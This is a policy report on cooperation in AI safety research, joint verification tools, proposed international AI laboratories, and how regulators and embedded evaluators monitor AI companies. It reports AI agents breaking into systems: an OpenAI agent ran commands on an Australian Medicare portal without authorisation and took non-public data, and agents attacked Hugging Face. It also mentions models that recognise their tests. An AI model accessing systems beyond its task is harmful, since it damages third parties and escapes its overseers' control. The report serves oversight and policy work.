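Of these channels, the Alignment Project provides the most funding for new research. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers can apply for grants of up to £1 million, and private investors can back companies that develop alignment methods. Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other supporters include Anthropic, the Canadian institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

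In February 2026 OpenAI added about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund was then supporting 60 projects in eight countries, with an average of about £450,000 each at most. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives £27 million as the total, but The Alignment Project says on its website that it awarded more than that in the first round. If the website is right, the second round, which the organisers expected to hold later in 2026, depends on new money.

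The total is about $37 million, or around 7% of what private funders gave to AI safety in 2025. OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth of it, which supports the point that companies themselves gain from some safety research. The fund therefore depends partly on companies whose products its researchers may criticise, though UK AISI's leadership and an outside advisory board should give them some protection.

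The first grants are too recent to judge by their results. It is also hard to tell how much research the fund has added, because some of its supporters might have spent the same money on alignment anyway.

None of the supporters named at the launch is Chinese. Chinese researchers can still use whatever the grant holders publish, at no cost to the funders. In the public-good model, this wider use makes the research more valuable.

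## What rival states could research together

A government that publishes its alignment research helps its rivals without letting their scientists into its laboratories. Joint research can produce things that publishing can't, such as a measuring device that both governments trust because both helped to build it. But it also shows each side how the other works, and it can make a rival stronger.

### How joint research can backfire

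*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers of cooperation. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, as training with human feedback did, and a leading country may have wanted to keep those gains for itself.

It might also help the rival in particular. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. So a tester who explains how to get the best performance out of a model also reveals ways to improve one.

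Some research would expose secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

Finally, a dishonest partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or use shared computers for something harmful. Visiting scientists could be spies. A speech posted on New Paradigms Forum, a national security website, warns that "co-opted students and researchers" may pass American technology to China.

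These dangers are smaller when the knowledge is already public, and a lot of it is. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main source of foreign co-authors, though most American safety research has no foreign co-authors.

### Four fields compared

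Bucknall and colleagues rated each danger in four fields of research, on a scale from minimal to moderate. The ratings are their own judgements, and none of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, so Chinese researchers might rate the dangers differently. Bucknall's team did not set out to study the benefits, but they mention some.

| Field | Likely gain | Main danger and its rating | Verdict |
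|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems and chips) | Tools that both sides trust and can use with their own equipment | Exposed hardware secrets, or hidden flaws that help a country cheat (minimal to moderate) | Well suited |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Common definitions and rules | Countries may steer standards to suit themselves (minimal) | Well suited |
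| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Pooled costs, and results that others can build on | Misuse, backdoors and exposed secrets (moderate) | Harder, but not to be ruled out |
| Evaluations | Comparable results and tests in more languages | Exposed secrets about weapons and hacking (moderate) | Harder, but not to be ruled out |

Protocols are the safest field because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how companies should protect a model's weights, without revealing their own security arrangements. But countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Chinese organisations, for example, have pushed through international telecommunications standards and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as exceptional.

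Writing protocols carries little danger, but the gain is also modest because it only records existing knowledge. For example, if nobody has a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, writing a protocol won't provide one.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster meant for safety experiments could also be used to train a model to hack, although partners who share the cluster have a better chance of noticing. Sharing software for running evaluations, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals much less.

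Evaluations vary even more in how safely rivals can work on them together. Two rivals could safely build a joint test of whether models make up facts. But a joint test of whether models can help with biological weapons might require experts to explain which steps are difficult, and that information would be useful to a weapons programme. Governments should therefore judge each project individually, since a judgement about the whole field is only a rough guide.

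Existing cooperation roughly follows the ratings: Chinese scientists have helped to write research priorities, but China has no part in the institutes' joint tests.

### A joint tool for checking agreements

Suppose the United States and China wanted to limit the computing power used for training, and decided to build a meter to record it in each other's data centres. The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues suggests how each danger would arise and what the designers could do about it.

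The meter probably wouldn't make AI more capable, because it would only check a claim about a training run. Some other verification research is riskier. For example, formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about.

The designers could avoid helping the rival by having the meter report only facts that both sides have agreed to reveal. It could report the number of operations and nothing about the model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

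Protecting other secrets is harder. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to measure its work, and an inspector who installs the meter in a data centre may notice how the centre's security systems work. Some researchers have proposed meters that don't depend on the chip's design, which would help keep that design secret but wouldn't stop inspectors from learning about the security systems.

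The most awkward danger is a backdoor, a flaw that a country could hide in the meter to make its own training runs look smaller. The partners could publish the whole design and pay a reward to anyone who finds a flaw. If ten independent teams each had a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that all ten missed it would be about 3%. That chance would be higher if the teams shared the same blind spots, and an intelligence agency that found a flaw might keep it secret and use it.

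By designing the meter together, both countries would also learn what it can't detect. If it covered only registered data centres, for example, both would know that either country could cheat in an unregistered one. They would therefore need other checks, such as spot checks on chip shipments.

Despite these problems, the case for doing this research jointly is strong, because neither government would readily trust a meter that the other had built alone, even a good one.

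### Exchanges between nuclear laboratories

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accident that could start a war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

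A much larger exchange began in November 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when a Soviet delegation asked Washington for help with the safety and security of its nuclear weapons. The United States helped develop accident-resistant containers for transporting them and provided armoured blankets, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*.

In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), participants recall that six American and about 30 Russian specialists met in Yekaterinburg in July 1993. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth only $500,000 in total. The two governments signed a formal agreement on more sensitive exchanges in December 1994, after the workshops had shown that the scientists could work together.

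The ground rules for the laboratories' scientific exchanges limited them to unclassified topics with no direct application to warheads and required that both countries benefit (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). Both sides kept to safe topics, but Lev Ryabev, a senior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry, told the center that joint work on computing and physics had helped the scientists who maintained Russia's nuclear weapons. He meant this as a benefit, but it is also the danger that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

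The people who ran the exchange are not neutral judges of its success, and conditions were unusually favourable. Russia badly needed help, and Sandia, the lead American laboratory, spent at least 80% of its project money in Russia. By contrast, the United States and China are now competing for the lead in AI, and companies hold most of the knowledge. One American participant recalled that even in the 1990s the government's procedures were "geared to preventing collaboration". American laboratories also exchanged nuclear security techniques with China, but only from 1994 to 1999.

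Civil nuclear power gives sceptics a less encouraging precedent. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the Chinese nuclear industry's success to its systematic acquisition of foreign technology. But a reactor is a valuable product, whereas a better container for warheads mainly prevents accidents. In AI, a shared form for reporting incidents is more like the container, and a new training method is more like the reactor.

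### Plans for a joint laboratory

Some people want countries to go beyond separate projects and build a laboratory together. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would like the world's best scientists to work together at such a laboratory on the final steps towards human-level AI.

The label covers very different plans. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and finds no consistent view of what the organisation would be for. Three plans show the range:

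| | European "CERN for AI" | AI Safety Project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | European countries, by pooling resources | Governments, companies and civil society, in unspecified shares | Member states, in unspecified shares |
| What it would build | Competitive general-purpose AI | Safety methods and tests | Safer advanced AI, under a worldwide monopoly |
| Who would hold the models | Presumably the new centre | Mostly the companies, which would grant access | The consortium |

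The European plan is mainly meant to catch up with the leading AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *CERN for AI* that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models. It estimates in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If each cost $60,000, the chips alone would cost $12 billion, more than 20 times what private funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The think tank also wants the proposed centre to be safe and democratically accountable, but the project would add another frontier developer.

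The EU's proposed "CERN for AI" would not bring rival states together. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success. Her spokeswoman then said the comparison was symbolic and the scheme was normally for EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might therefore be left out. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), two professors still call for one well-funded centre instead of scattered data centres.

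One of the institutions that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes is an AI Safety Project, which would do only safety research. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, and would negotiate access to companies' models. The American and British governments would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries could join later. It would publish its safety findings, but its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. These rights would give countries a reason to pay for research that they could otherwise use for free.

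*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most radical plan. A consortium for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a computing limit, and governments would order cloud companies to block anyone else who tried. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so every developer covered by that law would have to stop training models above the proposed limit.

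MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would build more capable models only after they had succeeded. Their early products might be scientific tools that all members could share, such as successors to DeepMind's protein-folding system. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap would let the researchers do this work without having to race anyone.

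### CERN as a model

After the Second World War, no European country could match American or Soviet science alone. Niels Bohr and other leading physicists lobbied for a shared laboratory, according to Chatham House. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts how the founding countries signed a binding treaty and pooled their money. The laboratory, CERN, grew into the world's leading one for particle physics. A treaty could similarly protect a joint AI laboratory's budget when a new government lost interest.

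CERN also took five years to set up. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in 1949, and CERN was founded in 1954. That would be far too slow for anyone who shares Amodei's fear of what a swarm of AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

CERN also has an easier task, because companies don't compete in particle physics and it can share its findings without hurting anyone's business. In AI, companies already have the best equipment and many of the best researchers. Even CERN will work with a company, Mistral AI, on a model for physics, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

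CERN's history is also weak evidence for a monopoly like MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN controls unique equipment, but that is because the equipment costs so much, and no treaty forbids other countries from building particle accelerators.

The International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, both include the United States and Russia. They are better evidence that rival superpowers can run a laboratory together than CERN, whose founders were European countries. But ITER is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues expected private fusion companies to overtake it. If a joint AI laboratory fell even two years behind, it would be studying systems that few people still used.

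### Objections to a joint laboratory

A laboratory that hired 200 technical safety researchers would take about a third of the roughly 600 counted in 2025, many from companies where they could influence real products. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests letting researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a company. It also predicts that the project's prestige will attract people who don't yet work on AI safety, though they would still need experienced supervisors.

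Companies may also refuse to share their newest models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* replies that outsiders can do many evaluations by sending a model questions and reading its answers. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but they can often study an older model. This reply was more convincing in 2023, before models could recognise most of their tests and before Anthropic reportedly withheld a model even from Britain's AI Security Institute.

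A laboratory that did get access would be an obvious target for spies. The AI Safety Project could limit who joins and what each researcher sees, but every restriction would make it less international. MAGIC would go much further, with isolated computers, strict background checks and the threat of prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and kept its nature secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

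They also acknowledge that MAGIC's own safety research could be dangerous. If its scientists found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, others could use the method to make the largest models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with its members.

That would leave a lot of power in one organisation. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that a few companies already make these decisions in private, and that MAGIC would let every country join and share the benefits. But most members would accept the ban without seeing the most advanced research, and the proposal doesn't specify how they would vote. A single laboratory might also choose the wrong approach. To reduce that risk, Hausenloy and colleagues would allow a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would be somewhat less secure.

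They leave open how governments could be persuaded to accept the ban. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a CERN for AI but thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that suits both companies and governments. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is more critical, arguing that the realistic versions would add little safety, while the useful ones would require all the companies to pause and merge. It favors a treaty banning the most dangerous AI, followed by an inspection agency, because it considers enforcement and political will the main bottleneck. But someone would have to develop inspection tools that both sides trust.

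A much smaller laboratory could do that. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared computing cluster where partners could also try out verification methods. If its researchers used only models that anyone can download, companies wouldn't have to hand over secret weights, and neither country would gain a model it couldn't already get. These models would be some months behind the best ones, but that would matter little for testing a meter.

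## What a monitor needs to see inside an AI company

A meter in a data centre could show how much computing power a company used to train a model. The meter wouldn't show how the model behaved in tests, what the company's staff use it for, or whether it has broken into anyone's systems. The company holds nearly all of this information and has reasons to keep some of it private.

### Six kinds of information

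To judge whether a developer is acting safely, an outside body needs to know about six things:

| Information | Who holds it | How a monitor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for large training runs | Executives and the staff who allocate chips; a cloud provider may know part of it | Compulsory notice before or during the run |
| Test results before and after safeguards | Testing teams and any outside testers | Company reports, with an auditor repeating some tests |
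| Internal use of unreleased models | Engineers, in logs of use and permissions | Embedded evaluators |
| Incident logs | Safety and security teams; victims know part of it | Compulsory reports, backed up by whistleblowers |
| Security of the weights | The security team | Confidential audits |
| How far AI is building its successors | Research managers, in logs and staff surveys | Embedded evaluators or a legal demand |

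Notice of a training run is most useful when it comes early, because a regulator can then ask for tests during the run.

A monitor needs test results from before and after the company adds safeguards. If a model doesn't help with a cyberattack, it may be incapable of helping, or a filter may be stopping it. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

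Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, an outside monitor would want to know whether the company's own monitoring covers every place where staff run a model.

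A company's incident log may be much longer than its list of public disclosures. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. Even a complete log covers only the incidents the company noticed, and OpenAI at first missed the Hugging Face break-in.

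Security differs from the other five because publishing a list of weak points would help anyone who wanted to steal the weights. An auditor should read the list in confidence and publish only an overall judgement.

The hardest thing to measure is how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of research tasks in August depends on what the company counts as leading. Its February 2026 report on the subject relied heavily on private evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic published summaries of this evidence, which included its own tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. A monitor with the underlying data could recalculate the figures under one definition and compare several companies.

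### Five ways to get it

Self-reporting is the cheapest method, since the company already has the information and nobody has to visit. It works well for facts that others can check, such as which models are on sale, but badly for facts that would embarrass the company. The company also decides how to define and present the facts it reports. A legal penalty for false statements helps only if someone might discover the truth.

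An auditor checks a company's claims against the evidence for them. For one such review, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). An auditor can use material like this to find a weak argument or an unsupported number, but would have much more trouble noticing that a company had left out a damaging document. Auditing therefore works best with a company that wants an honest opinion.

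Auditors may also depend financially on the companies they audit. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer and could expect nine more years of work. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, publishing it would reduce the auditor's expected revenue by $18 million. Concern for its reputation might still keep the auditor honest, but only if outsiders could tell that a report had been too lenient.

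Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company to let it back in. A regulator could reduce this dependence further by choosing the auditors itself and charging all developers a fee to pay for them.

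With a statutory demand, an authority orders a company to hand over information and can fine it for refusing or lying. The company can't end the relationship, as it can with an evaluator it invited. But the authority has to know what to ask for, and it won't request test results for an internal model it has never heard of. If it has few technical staff, it may not understand the answer. Companies can also delay by disputing the scope of a request.

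Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They can watch training, read internal documents and talk to the people doing the work. This makes it easier to discover what to ask for, because they may notice a problem that no form covers. However, the company usually sets their terms, they may come to see things as their colleagues do, and the company has far more material than a small team can read.

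Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has deliberately hidden, including from its auditors, but they are unpredictable. Somebody has to notice a problem, understand it and risk a career to report it, and one employee may misread a decision that makes sense to the rest of the company. Legal protection reduces the risk to the employee. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger, but its special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of a hidden incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

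### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since their pledges

In a September essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same and to give evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to that promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in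 public without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish, NDTV reported. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trains its models can be valuable to a rival, but the same details can be essential for judging the risk.

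Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who use methods developed over decades. His firm works in AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but a rough calculation supports his point. Anthropic's automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 transcripts. If each of the six read 20 a day and did nothing else, they would need more than three years to read them all.

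Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time and staff would make such an investigation more reliable, even if the company granted no further access.

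On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could subvert OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training.

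Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an inspection, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. He welcomes the four agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the reasoning the models write out as they work. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models,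 so the public won't learn what it finds about the systems outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

OpenAI also restricts evaluators' conversations with its staff. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it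 expects to deepen the arrangements.

Under the agreements, Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Readers will therefore be able to tell whether the evaluators looked and found nothing or were unable to look, at least on questions the evaluators thought to ask.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused him of misrepresenting the planned initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that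 OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But Apollo is supposed to judge whether models misbehaved during internal use as well as training, and the records of one training run would hardly be enough for that.

Good access would not be enough if the company ignored the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its results do not influence decisions about development. To give findings that influence, a company could, for example, promise in advance to delay a model until it had answered any serious finding in writing.

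### What the rules require

Evaluators work on terms that a company has accepted, while a law can oblige the company to report whether it likes the terms or not. The main rules differ a great deal in what they cover:

| Rule | What companies must disclose | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations; serious incidents; documents on request | European Commission | Two weeks for notice of a model; "without undue delay" for incidents; a set deadline for each request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
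| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The public | Model report by release | $1 million per violation |
| | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; normally every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; safety incidents | The public; state authorities | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
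| White House Accord | Results of internal and outside checks | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline | None |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Security assessment and algorithm filing; training data and methods on inspection | Internet regulator and other agencies | Before public launch for services that can influence public opinion | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

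The European Union has the widest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a large model while the company is still training it.

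The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and request access to the source code. It can ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission must state the purpose of each request for information and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, compared with California's $1 million.

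A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the Act's details. Companies that follow it report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The EU's whistleblower protection law has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The Act's biggest gap is internal use. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company might therefore use an unreleased model for months to build the next one without having to tell the Commission much about it.

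California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law doesn't require an outside audit of either.

SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly, with most categories requiring death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on that exception, and lawyers could argue over whether it applied. A much simpler rule would require a report whenever a model accesses an outside computer system without permission.

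New York and Illinois have also passed laws. New York's gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline gives other companies a better chance to protect themselves against the same kind of attack, though a company's first report will often contain mistakes that need correcting later.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, handles the assessments and filings that many chatbots need before they open to the public. It and other agencies can inspect a service and require its provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. American regulators have no general power like this over AI models. However, the Chinese rules were written largely with public content in mind, and they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

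Several Chinese ministries share the remaining supervision, which includes industrial policy and cybersecurity. One agency might know about a company's data centres, another about a security breach and a third about its chatbot, without any of them seeing how the three are connected. The Chinese government's ability to act quickly against a public service it dislikes is weak evidence that it knows what the country's AI developers do internally.

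### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

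The Accord covers some of the right things, including monitoring during training and models that break into other systems. It may have had an effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators. It also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

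But the Accord is voluntary, and it lacks nearly everything outsiders would need to tell whether a company was keeping it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor. Nobody has to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government, and a company that broke its promise would face no penalty. The six companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, and strict ones could close some of these gaps.

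### Companies testing each other's models

Rival developers have the expertise to test each other's models, and unlike a hired auditor, they don't depend on the other company for business. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, but that two general-purpose models behaved worryingly when asked to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models respected the order of priority among instructions but did less well at resisting jailbreaks. Each company published both praise and criticism of the other's models, so neither seems to have used the exercise mainly as an advertisement.

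A plan to make such tests more formal seems to have failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described ongoing negotiations over a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through.

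The loss for monitoring is limited because the deal covered only models already on sale. Neither company would have learned about the other's internal models, incident logs or training plans. Each would also have had a reason to soften its report on the other if it feared a harsh one in return.

Cooperation between competitors also raises legal doubts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the largest developers agreed on a safety test that every model must pass before release, the test could keep dangerous models off the market, but it could also keep out smaller rivals that can't afford it. Federal guidelines used to describe which kinds of cooperation were legally safe. The government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

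In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

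An agreement to delay products is much more vulnerable to an antitrust claim than an exchange of safety tests, because a delay directly affects what customers can buy. Embedded evaluators are even safer, since each company can contract with METR or Apollo without making an agreement with a competitor. Shared release standards and groups that give only their members access to a powerful model are riskier.

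New guidelines could remove much of the doubt, depending on the threshold they set. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, has proposed 25% of the market for joint research and development. That might protect two small developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic together could easily exceed it.

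## How monitoring works when the company is in another country

California and the European Union have laws that at least let them demand reports from AI companies. Australia had no such law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

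The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. It also retrieved health statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

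The public learned of the breach 98 days later:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | – |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 30 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 9 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 5 |

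The first delay was the longest. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A duty to monitor agents during tests could have shortened this delay to hours. OpenAI now does this voluntarily, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that this monitoring let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

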